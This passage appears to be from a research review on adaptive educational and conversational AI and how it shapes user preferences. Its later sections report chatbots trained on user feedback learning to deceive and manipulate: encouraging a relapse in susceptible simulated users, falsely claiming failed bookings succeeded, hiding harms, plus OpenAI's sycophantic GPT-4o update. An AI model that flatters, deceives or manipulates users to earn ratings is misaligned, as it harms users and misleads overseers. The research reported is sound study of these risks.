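Two more right answers raise the estimate to 0.87 and then 0.98. If the program requires 0.95, the pupil moves on, perhaps to subtracting fractions.

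A wrong first answer would have cut the estimate from 0.10 to 0.007, but the second step would then have raised it to 0.26, because the model assumes that pupils learn from practice. A pupil who got every problem wrong would stay at about 0.27. A rising estimate is therefore poor evidence that a program works. Three correct answers copied from a friend would raise the estimate to 0.98, just as three of the pupil's own would.

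### Tests outside the loop

To find out whether a tutoring program has taught students anything, researchers have to test them without it. Few studies of generative AI in education do this well. In a November review for Stanford University's AI Hub for Education, Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) counted 52 papers with strong causal evidence in a collection of 1,686, or about 3 per cent. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026), an Education Week report on the review, adds that almost all the promising uses came with caveats.

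Of the 868 papers added since the previous review, 201 were randomised trials or similar comparisons, but only 32 met the reviewers' standard. This strictness seems justified, because some broader summaries are unreliable. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit that found serious flaws in studies pooling the evidence on AI in education, all of which had reached favourable conclusions.

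Two trials in the Stanford review deal directly with adapting to what students know. Chung and colleagues gave 770 Taiwanese high school students the same AI tutor for a five-month programming course. For some students, the software chose the order of practice problems based on their behaviour, while the others followed a fixed order from easy to hard. The students given the adaptive order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a certification test taken without help, which would move an average student ahead of about 56 per cent of the comparison group.

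Oreopoulos and colleagues tested an AI tutor that gave hints and explanations to nearly 7,000 US pupils on a maths platform. The tutor slowed their practice and did not improve their overall results on a later test. When the platform required three right answers in a row before a pupil could advance, the tutor improved performance on one of the practised items, but not overall results.

Adapting to a student's knowledge can therefore help, but the gains are modest and inconsistent. Even in the Taiwanese trial, students may have benefited because they were more engaged rather than because the difficulty of the problems suited them better.

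### Stories that children are likely to finish

Freadom is an app for Indian children aged 3 to 12 who are learning to read in English. It offers short illustrated stories, usually with a quiz. Editors used to choose the stories, and children in the same school year got the same selection. In *Personalized Recommendations in EdTech*, Agrawal, Athey and colleagues (2022) replaced the editors' choices in one section of the app with the 15 stories that an algorithm predicted each child would engage with most.

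The algorithm counted a finished story as 1, an abandoned story as 0.5, a look at the description as 0.3, and a skipped story as 0. The trial ran for two weeks in 2021 and covered children who had already interacted with at least 60 stories. The table gives averages for the roughly 3,000 who opened the app during the trial.

| Average per child over two weeks | Editors' choices | Personalised stories |
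|---|---|---|
| Engagement score, personalised section | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Stories finished, personalised section | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Engagement score, whole app | 3.79 | 4.32 |
| Stories finished, whole app | 1.89 | 2.25 |
| Minutes spent on finished stories, whole app | 12.7 | 15.2 |

Engagement rose by 60 per cent in the personalised section and by 14 per cent across the app, though the data are consistent with an app-wide increase of anywhere from zero to about 28 per cent. The app-wide increase was also small in absolute terms, with the average child finishing about a third of a story more in two weeks.

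Agrawal and colleagues did not measure learning, so nobody knows whether the children read any better as a result. They acknowledge that the stories a child is most likely to finish may not be the ones that teach the most. The scoring rule could work against learning, because a hard story that a child struggles halfway through scores 0.5, while an easy one that the child races through scores 1.

The trial also did not measure whether the children's interests changed. However, nearly all the gain came from children who had mostly read less popular stories before the trial, when the app was not personalised, so they must have looked for these stories themselves. This suggests that their unusual tastes came first and the algorithm saved them the search, which is preference discovery. Whether two weeks or two years of such stories would then strengthen those tastes is unknown. After the trial,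 the company gave the personalised section to every eligible child, which ended the comparison.

### Liking a lesson and learning from it

If students could tell how much they were learning, a program could safely adapt to their opinions. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) tested whether students can judge their learning, using 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard. For one class, a randomly chosen half attended a polished lecture in which the instructor solved example problems while students filled in the answers. The other half tried the same problems in small groups before getting the same solutions. The halves swapped methods for the next class, which covered a different topic.

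Students who had worked on the problems themselves scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on a test immediately afterwards, enough to put an average student ahead of about two-thirds of those who had heard the lecture. Yet they rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower and were less keen to have all their physics classes taught that way. Of the 17 students interviewed, 15 described the group classes as disjointed and 14 mentioned frustration or confusion. Deslauriers and colleagues think students mistake the smoothness of a lecture for learning and their own effort for a failure to learn.

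A program trained on these students' ratings would give them lectures, and one trained on their test scores would give them problems to solve. Students' opinions can still be useful in other settings. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a trial with a similar design, students felt they had learned more from the active classes. They were older and already had a degree, and in the Harvard study, too, the students who knew more physics were better judges of what they had learned. The people who most need teaching may be the least able to guide a program with their impressions of it.

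Students can also prefer a chatbot to study methods that teach them more. In a trial included in the Stanford review, Kreijkes and colleagues asked 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 in England to study two passages by using a chatbot, taking notes or doing both. The pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful, but those who used it alone understood and remembered the least.

Things that feel hard are not always good for people. In a study of 199 US college students, Cao and colleagues compared a chatbot that immediately gave the answer and an explanation with one that first offered encouragement and hints. The hints took more mental effort and made students feel more independent, but students who got the answers immediately did better on the later test.

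### Matching lessons to "learning styles"

According to the theory of learning styles, the kind of lesson a student prefers is a guide to what will work for that student. A student who likes pictures, for example, would be considered a visual learner and should get pictures. The theory appeals to designers of adaptive programs because a few weeks of clicks would reveal which format each student prefers.

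A fair test of matching lessons to learning styles has to sort students by their supposed style, randomly assign them to different formats and then give everyone the same exam. Suppose visual learners score 70 after a lesson with pictures and 60 after one with text. This supports matching only if verbal learners do better with text. If they also score 70 with pictures and 60 with text, the school should give everyone pictures, regardless of style.

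In 2008 the psychologist Harold Pashler and three colleagues searched for studies with this design and found very few, several of which contradicted the theory. Beth Rogowsky, Barbara Calhoun and Paula Tallal ran such a test in 2015 with adults who either listened to part of a non-fiction book or read it. People whose format matched their preferred style did not understand the material significantly better, immediately or two weeks later.

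People do have these preferences, so a program that followed them would probably get good ratings, but it wouldn't teach any better. It might also give someone who avoids text less practice at reading, though these experiments were too short to detect that.

### Practice with an AI that gives answers

By 2025 more than half of US middle and high school students were using AI for school, according to a RAND survey cited in *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* (Barnard, Fesler and Loeb). When a student asks a chatbot for the answer to a practice problem, the student's immediate wish conflicts with the purpose of the exercise, which is to learn by working it out.

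*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) measured the harm to learning that unrestricted AI can cause. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial involved nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes at a Turkish high school, over four 90-minute maths sessions. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third with GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' guidance and gave hints but not answers.

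GPT Base raised students' scores on the practice problems by 48 per cent, and GPT Tutor raised them by 127 per cent. All the students then sat an exam without AI. Those who had practised with GPT Base scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had a chatbot. GPT Tutor largely removed this harm, but its users did not do better in the exam to match their gains in practice. A company that looked only at practice scores would have judged both programs very successful.

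This problem of copied answers in knowledge tracing seems to have reached real platforms. In another study from the Stanford review, Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million interactions on ALEKS, an adaptive maths program. After the release of ChatGPT, older students spent less time on practice problems that were easy to paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs, which were harder to paste. On supervised questions testing what they had retained, their odds of answering the easily pasted kind correctly fell by about 25 per cent relative to the kind with graphs. For students who would otherwise have got 80 per cent right, that is a drop to 75 per cent. The students were not randomly assigned to use AI, but a general decline in maths is an unlikely explanation because it should have affected both kinds of problem.

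AI help does not always have this effect. When Contractor and Reyes asked 211 US undergraduates to learn about an unfamiliar technical subject, those who used AI knew more about it a week later than those who used traditional resources. The gains lasted better among students who mainly asked for explanations than among those who mainly had the AI draft their essays. But the students chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been more interested in learning.

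Help with answers may also make people less willing to make an effort. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes with an AI assistant, people who lost access to it did worse than those who had never had it, and they gave up more often.

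This comes close to an equal-menu test, because both groups faced the same problems without help and could choose whether to persist. Liu and colleagues suggest that the people who had used AI had come to expect immediate answers. But that group had also practiced less, so the problems may have felt harder to them, and losing a useful tool halfway through is annoying in itself. To show that people had acquired a lasting dislike of effort, the researchers would have to retest them a few weeks later on problems matched to each person's ability.

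One possible remedy is to decide for students when they may have help. Rotter and colleagues trained a system to control chatbot access during reading tasks for 105 university students in Spain. Those students scored higher on the final test than students with unrestricted access, but not significantly higher than students with no chatbot. In *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026), the economist David Deming would rather have students restrain themselves, like Odysseus tied to the mast. Students who choose a limit in advance are following their own considered preference, whereas the software in the Spanish trial imposed the limit on them.

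### Do students come to like the subject?

If a program sets algebra problems about football for a football fan, the fan may end up liking algebra, a preference shift that most teachers would welcome. Unlike Freadom, the program uses an interest the student already has to build a new one.

In 2013 the education researcher Candace Walkington published a trial with 145 ninth-grade students using an adaptive algebra program. For one unit, half of them got story problems about their interests, such as sport, music or films, and the rest got the usual versions of the same problems. The first group worked faster and more accurately. Four units after the personalised problems had stopped, they were still better at turning ordinary story problems into equations, which is evidence of a lasting effect on skill but not of one on preferences.

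A later trial by Matthew Bernacki and Walkington (2018) also measured interest. Students randomly assigned to get personalised problems found the work more interesting at the time, and students who found it more interesting went on to report more interest in mathematics itself. The second result is a correlation, which would also appear if some students were already becoming more interested in maths. The trial is still some of the closest evidence that an adaptive program can give people a new and lasting preference.

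Other attempts to raise interest have been less successful. In a trial included in the Stanford review, Fütterer and colleagues had 241 German pupils study physics or English with a chatbot. Some pupils also got prompts about why the subject was useful, and others got prompts about how to study. Neither version raised interest more than the standard chatbot, and the prompts about how to study made the subject seem less relevant.

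An AI tool can also reduce students' motivation when they don't use it themselves. Sungu and colleagues gave a chatbot to a random group of teachers in Türkiye for a semester. The teachers used it mainly to produce teaching materials, which they seldom revised much. Their students lost some intrinsic motivation and confidence compared with other teachers' students, although nobody had told the students about the AI.

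These studies rely on questionnaires, and pupils may report an interest in maths because they know the teacher would like to hear it. A stronger test would be to offer both groups the same optional courses a year later and count how many pupils choose maths.

### Whose aim it is

Many people who would object to a feed that changed their tastes accept being changed by a teacher, partly because the teacher's aim is public. Parents who sign a child up for a reading app expect the child to become a better reader, and can complain if that does not happen. They can also check the child's progress with an exam outside the program, whereas users of a feed have no agreed measure of whether it has done them any good.

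Consent supports the case less than it first appears to. The Harvard students knew that they would experience two teaching methods, and nearly all agreed to take part. Children rarely have that choice. About 30 per cent of those in the Freadom trial came to the app through schools and similar partners, and the children who got personalised stories did not know that anything had changed. An adult had usually consented for them, but to an app that teaches reading, which is not quite the same as consenting to an algorithm that maximises the number of stories they finish.

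The main objection is that the designer's aims can replace the student's. Knowledge tracing follows only the skills on the designer's list. A pupil who spends ten minutes drawing circles to find out why the rule for adding fractions works gets no credit unless understanding the rule is on that list. An outside exam can show that the program achieved its stated aim, but it cannot show that the student had any reason to share that aim, because the school or the government chose what the exam covers.

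Students often come to approve of their education later, like adults who are glad that someone made them practise the piano. This approval is a limited defence, because the education helped to form the judgement behind it, much as Bob's conversion led him to rate conspiracy theories highly. A better defence of teaching skills is that it usually leaves the old options open. A child who has learned to read can still decide to watch cooking videos. Teaching a child to love reading needs more justification, because it changes what the child will choose.

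How the influence works also matters. At the start of another physics course, an instructor spent 20 minutes explaining the evidence for active learning, including the finding that students feel they learn less from it. By the end of the semester, more than 65 per cent of the students said their opinion of the method had improved significantly. There was no comparison group, so a semester of experience might have persuaded them anyway. But the instructor gave them reasons they could examine and reject, which brings the resulting preference closer to an endorsed one.

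In practice, students often ignore the designer's aims. Riley (2026), in *The 50 Percent Problem*, recalls Laurence Holt's argument that the gains reported for online maths programs often apply only to the 5 per cent of students who use them as intended. By contrast, students have taken up generative AI without urging. A company whose teaching program goes unused has a reason to make it adapt to what students enjoy. The company can still advertise better maths results, and only a test it does not control would show whether the program improves students' maths or only pleases them.

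## Conversational AI: changes in users and changes in the model

A chatbot can adapt within a conversation, because each reply depends on what the user has written so far. Over weeks or months, the company can also retrain the model on users' ratings, which changes how it replies to everyone.

*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes the fast loop with two rules, one for how the user responds to the conversation so far and one for how the model does. The user's first message depends only on the user's rule, but every later message depends on both. So if a user asks for reassurance in their tenth message, the chatbot's earlier replies may be part of the reason.

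Researchers have mostly studied the two halves of the slow loop separately. Experiments on real people have used chatbots that were not being retrained, and the main experiment on retraining used simulated users.

### Five minutes with a listener

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall an emotional experience from the past month and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one or the other, regardless of preference, for five minutes of text chat. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in another. Both the AI and the human listeners had instructions to be supportive.

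Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of the people who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person.

Most of the gap between the two groups came from the five-minute conversations with humans. Going by the group sizes in the paper, 67.7 per cent of the AI group had wanted an AI to begin with, so the share rose by only about 2 points. In the human group it fell from 62.2 to 45.5 per cent, or about 17 points. The comparison is slightly rough, because the first question offered "another participant" and the second "a human stranger".

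### A changed preference or a corrected belief

Someone who picks the AI next time may have changed what they want, or may have learned that the AI provides what they already wanted. Shi and colleagues have some evidence on this. Before the conversation, participants used seven-point scales to rate what they expected from each kind of listener, and afterwards they rated what they had got from their own listener.

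People who talked to the AI found it 1.07 points more emotionally supportive than they had expected. People who talked to a stranger found the stranger 1.23 points less judgmental than expected. These two qualities also best predicted whom people chose at the start. Those who wanted the AI had expected it to be much less judgmental than a person, so talking to a stranger who was less judgmental than expected removed much of their reason for choosing it.

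These findings are more consistent with participants correcting a belief than with their forming a new preference. They may always have wanted to feel heard without being judged, and in five minutes they learned something about who could provide that.

The data cannot show whether participants' preferences changed or only their beliefs about the listeners, because participants rated only the listener they had been given. A better test would ask everyone about both kinds of listener after the conversation. If people with the same beliefs about both still chose the AI more often after talking to an AI, their preference would have changed. Another test would have some people read transcripts of typical conversations instead of taking part in one. If reading shifted their choices as much as taking part did, information would be enough to explain the result.

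People who correct a belief after a five-minute conversation may still be wrong about the longer run. The AI wrote an average of 57 words per turn, while the human listeners, who were strangers doing a paid task, wrote 15. A friend who says little in one conversation may still help later, for example by bringing dinner the next day.

The ratings also depended on what people had wanted. The AI scored clearly above human listeners only among people who had chosen an AI. A language model scored the AI's replies to these people as no more empathetic than its replies to others. This matters for any company that learns from ratings, since most people who rate a chatbot have chosen to use it.

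### A month of daily conversations

Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could pick more than one option, so the percentages in the table add up to more than 100.

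| Daily topic | Would choose an AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Compared with the non-personal group, both other groups moved towards AI, but only the personal group moved significantly away from humans. Nearly three-quarters of people in the personal group would still choose a human.

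Mere exposure is an unlikely explanation, because the non-personal group used the same chatbot just as regularly and did not become keener to confide in it. What people learn from confiding in a chatbot seems to matter more than familiarity with it. A modest amount of confiding may be enough. Only 9.6 per cent of conversations in the open-ended group were mainly about emotional support, compared with 43.1 per cent in the personal group, yet the two groups' preferences shifted towards AI by similar amounts.

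These results call for caution, partly because the groups differed at the start by more than random assignment would normally produce. In the personal group, 31.6 per cent were already willing to choose an AI, compared with 20.2 per cent in the non-personal group. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled were in the final analysis, and different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for starting preferences, which helps but cannot fully correct these problems. The final survey came at the end of the month of daily use, so some of the shift could be habit that would fade. The trial also recorded only whom people said they would turn to.

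Users whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose an AI at the end. This correlation doesn't show that validation affected their choice, since people who open up more also give a chatbot more feelings to validate. Researchers have to vary the amount of validation to find out whether it has an effect.

### An agreeable chatbot

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to affirm a user's views and reasoning whether or not this is warranted. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied sycophancy by giving GPT-4o three different sets of instructions. The sycophantic version supported whatever the user thought. The neutral version gave several perspectives without taking sides, and a second step removed any remaining validating language. The third version challenged the user.

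In the longest of their studies, 1,364 people either had 12 conversations over three weeks with one of these versions or were assigned no chatbot. The conversations were about possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where flattery could do harm.

Every week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. People still leaned towards friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group, equivalent to about one person in three moving by one point. The difference appeared early and persisted, but the published results show no sign that it kept growing.

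The two groups were rating different chatbots, so this result does not show that anyone's tastes had changed. A person who has always liked feeling understood would rate the sycophantic chatbot higher, much as players with fixed tastes play more when a puzzle game gets easier.

Participants' satisfaction with their social lives is more informative, since both groups were judging the same sort of thing. It averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group, although the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think that being easily understood by a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. A statistical analysis linked this smaller difference to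 the lower satisfaction, but the link is only suggestive because the researchers could not randomly assign how understood people felt.

In a separate test with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people put more blame on the other person in a quarrel. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the chatbot turned people against their friends by taking their side in every quarrel.

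These effects are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation each. The comparison is with a neutral chatbot, so the drop in satisfaction does not by itself show that people would have been happier with no chatbot.

In another of their studies, 500 new participants talked briefly to all three versions, without labels, and picked one to continue with. The sycophantic version won 54.6 per cent of the choices, compared with the third expected from random picking. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A company that used these choices to select one version for everybody would have selected the sycophantic one, even though 45 per cent of people preferred another version.

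The chatbots in the trial had fixed styles, and the researchers deleted the chat history after every conversation. Like the experiments of Shi and colleagues, the trial therefore shows how a particular chatbot style affects people, not what happens when a chatbot gradually adapts to them.

### Chatbots that remember

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a five-day trial at Google DeepMind, comes closer to testing adaptation. In the trial, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. For one group, the chatbot used a summary of the previous days' conversations. For another, it used a profile based on a long questionnaire that participants had filled in beforehand. A control group's chatbot kept no information about them between days. Only the version that used summaries was adaptive in the sense used here, because the questionnaire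 profile never changed.

Over the five days, people came to feel closer to the chatbot and to find it more useful and competent, at much the same rate in all three groups. Repeated conversation mattered more for these outcomes than adaptation did, even though people noticed the personalisation and rated both personalised versions as knowing them far better than the control version did.

After the trial, people in the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking other people for advice than before. Those whose chatbot had used the questionnaire showed no such decline for friends and experts, though only the difference for experts was statistically significant. This is contrary to what critics of personalisation might expect. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a file of facts feels more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend. The trial had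 no group without a chatbot, so five days of thinking about difficult relationships could also have contributed to the decline in the control and memory groups.

The chatbot's memory may have led people to disclose more about themselves. The number of personal details in their messages grew faster in the memory group than in the control group, although people did not report more intimate conversations. If this result holds up, a chatbot with memory gets more information to adapt to, and its users may not notice.

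The trial was short, and nobody was training the chatbot to keep people talking or to earn good ratings. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) studied a commercial product over a longer period. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. According to its title, sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with other people. But unlike the trial, the study was observational, and many of these users may have turned to a companion because their friendships were already fading. Nearly two-thirds of the original users also did not take the second survey, and a statistical correction can only partly make up for that.

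### Training on ratings

Users also change the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. The company starts with a model that has learned to predict text, then trains it on examples of good answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, the company scores them with reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure things such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer.

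An invented example shows how users' ratings can reward flattery. Suppose 100 people show a chatbot their business plans, of which 70 are sound and 30 are poor. People who get praise give a thumbs-up 80 per cent of the time, and people who get criticism do so 40 per cent of the time. The two policies then earn:

praise every plan: 100 × 0.8 = 80

praise only sound plans: (70 × 0.8) + (30 × 0.4) = 68

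Training on these ratings favours praising everything. Nobody in the example has asked to be misled, and most of the praise is deserved.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how far such training could go. The researchers used models that were small by later standards, mainly the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and had other language models play the users. In each round, they collected conversations, selected those with especially good or bad ratings, and trained the chatbot to produce more like the good ones and fewer like the bad ones.

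Within a few rounds, the chatbot had learned behaviour that its earlier safety training had nearly eliminated. It encouraged a simulated user to go back to drugs when the user wanted encouragement, and it claimed that a failed booking had gone through when the user couldn't see the error.

Most real users would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging a relapse, so the researchers made only some of the simulated users susceptible. Even when just 2 per cent were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage them to relapse, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

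Suppose, for example, that 20 users in 1,000 give a thumbs-up only to encouragement and the other 980 only to sound advice. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets 980 thumbs-up, and one that encourages everyone gets 20. A chatbot that can tell the two kinds of user apart can get all 1,000 by encouraging the 20 and giving the rest sound advice. Personalisation therefore removes the protection that the majority's good judgement would otherwise give the minority. It also makes the problem hard to detect. The chatbot trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

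The researchers also tried having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

In most of these tests the chatbot flattered tastes that the simulated users already had. One test came closer to changing the users, who were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking. If they tried it, they enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made them more likely to try it. It therefore gained by influencing the user, as Russell had predicted for recommenders, but Williams and colleagues admit that the set-up is unrealistic. They also trained over only one or two turns at a time. When they tried up to ten, training became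 unstable and the chatbot's behaviour was not significantly more harmful.

The experiment is good evidence about what models can learn from ratings that reward harm, but it cannot show how many real people give such ratings. Williams and colleagues point to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same period that did use human evaluators. It found that training on human feedback could lead models to mislead people about factual and coding questions, a milder problem than encouraging drug use.

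### The update OpenAI withdrew

Five months after that work appeared, a version of the problem occurred in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind it. The updated model flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

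OpenAI attributes the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone but caused it in combination. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the effects worse, though the company had no evidence that this happened broadly.

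The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A trial with a small group of users suggested that they liked the new version, while some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

This is the best-documented case of user ratings apparently helping to make a deployed chatbot more sycophantic, but it was not an experiment. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with the same update without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The episode also does not show that ChatGPT had changed anyone's preferences, because people who had always enjoyed praise would have given the same ratings.

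OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and offer more personalisation. Neither change is a safe remedy by itself. As with clickbait, giving more weight to long-term satisfaction might discourage flattery but reward slower kinds of influence, and later research suggests that personalisation can increase sycophancy.

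### Where sycophancy comes from

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta looked for sycophancy at three points between the collection of ratings and the finished product (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026). They counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim needed correction or qualification.

The study began with three public datasets in which people had compared chatbot responses and picked the better one. The table shows how often the preferred response was more or less agreeable than the alternative.

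| Dataset | Who compared the responses | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers playing users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People preferred responses that agreed with the user, but only slightly, and often when the user was right. When the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, people in the Chatbot Arena dataset favoured the more agreeable response by 23 percentage points, while those in the Community Alignment dataset slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

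Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the popular explanation that human ratings teach models to flatter. It does, but they audited the ratings without training a model on them, and training can magnify a slight bias. In their second experiment, for example, they trained two copies of a small model for each value they tested, such as supportiveness or social harmony. An automated judge rewarded the first copy for responses that showed the value, and another judge rewarded the second for the opposite. The first judge's instructions did not mention sycophancy, though some of them rewarded validating the user's views. After 10 steps of training, the copies trained towards the values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than those trained towards the opposites. After 1,000 steps, the gap was 2.95 points. The researchers had picked values likely to have this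 effect, and a random selection gave mixed results.

Personalisation had the largest effect. Across 14 models, putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the increase depended on the profile matching the user. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Placing a long conversation between the profile and the question weakened the effect. The study used invented users and questions designed to elicit inappropriate agreement, so these figures do not measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

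Personalisation can make a chatbot more sycophantic without retraining the model that all users share. A chatbot that stores what a user believes can start agreeing with that user more in the next conversation.

Two other studies examined stages of the training process, using open models whose developers had released versions from each stage studied. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests of sycophancy on three such models. After learning from example answers, the models were already about as sycophantic as they were at the end of training. The next stage, training on people's preferences between responses, raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. But larger models that had themselves been through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so human ratings may have had an influence that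 the study could not trace.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that the stage at which sycophancy appears depends on the kind of sycophancy. They gave 13 model versions multiple-choice questions, sometimes preceded by a remark such as "I think the answer is B". Models trained only to predict text already leaned towards the suggested answer, and a professor's suggestion moved them more than an unreliable person's. When a user merely expressed doubt about a correct answer, these models mostly kept it, while every version with later training gave it up more often.

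Models can therefore learn much of their sycophancy from ordinary text and example answers, without feedback from users. A chatbot's sycophancy is thus not by itself evidence that its users have been training it to flatter them. This is consistent with OpenAI's account, which concerns what happened when the company added a new signal from its own users to a model that had already been through these stages.

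### From changed users to changed ratings

In the full loop, a chatbot would change what its users like, those users would rate responses differently, and training on their ratings would produce a chatbot that changes them further. The trials by Shi and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues concern the first step. OpenAI's account and the simulations by Williams and colleagues concern how ratings affect a model. No study has yet shown both that real people whose preferences a chatbot has changed give different ratings and that those ratings alter the next model.

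In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants compared an ordinary model with several alternatives, including one trained on their own earlier ratings. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, people preferred the models trained on users' ratings to both the ordinary model and one that had only been given information about them. This shows that training a model on a person's ratings can produce one that the person likes better. But the experiment lasted less than an hour on average and was not designed to test whether earlier conversations had shaped those ratings.

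A little algebra shows why the missing link matters. Suppose that making a chatbot one point more flattering raises its users' liking for flattery by a points, and that each extra point of liking makes the next version b points more flattering. An initial increase of one point then leads to a further increase of ab after one round of retraining, (ab)² after two, and so on. If ab is below 1, the total approaches

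1 / (1 − ab)

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.5, this is about 1.18, so the loop adds less than a fifth to the original increase. With ab = 0.9, the loop multiplies the original increase by ten, and when ab is 1 or more, the flattery keeps growing until something else stops it. Nobody has measured a or b in real users, so nobody knows which case applies.

Researchers could measure both by extending the trial that Ibrahim and colleagues ran. After three weeks, people from the sycophantic and neutral groups would take an equal-menu test, rating the same unlabelled responses, some flattering and some not. (The 500 people who chose between three versions also had an equal menu, but they had not spent three weeks with any of them.) If the sycophantic group rated flattering responses higher than the neutral group did, their time with the chatbot would have changed what they reward. The researchers would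 then train one copy of a model on each group's ratings and see whether the copy trained on the sycophantic group's ratings flattered more.

The opposite could also happen. People tire of pictures they have seen too often, and if they also tire of praise, a would be negative and each round of retraining would partly undo the last. The three-week trial found hints of both effects. People in the sycophantic group felt more understood by their chatbot each week, but how good they felt after each conversation stayed the same or declined slightly.

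## Learning values from behaviour the system has influenced

One way to build AI systems that act in people's interests is to have them learn what people value from what people do. This is harder when the system has already influenced that behaviour. The observed behaviour may then be consistent with many different sets of values, and a system rewarded for satisfying the values it infers can earn reward by changing what people value.

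### One record, many values

In the invented cooking example, a user's odds of choosing a cooking video reached 4 in June, when her menu had two cooking videos for each non-cooking one. Her taste accounts for the remaining factor of 2, but the feed may have helped to form that taste:

4 = 2 (menu) × taste without the feed × effect of the feed on her taste

The last two factors have to multiply to 2. Without the feed, she might have preferred cooking by 2 to 1, or had no preference, or preferred other videos by 2 to 1, in which case the feed multiplied her odds by four. A system that leaves out its own effect will always infer the first. More clicks from the same feed won't distinguish these cases, because every click combines the same factors.

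People's mistakes also make it harder to infer their values from their behaviour. A beginner who keeps losing at chess could be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. To tell such cases apart, an algorithm would need assumptions about values. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give the example that somebody who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is a bad thing. Many of these assumptions are so obvious that nobody thinks to state them, and Gorman and Armstrong consider a complete handwritten list impractical.

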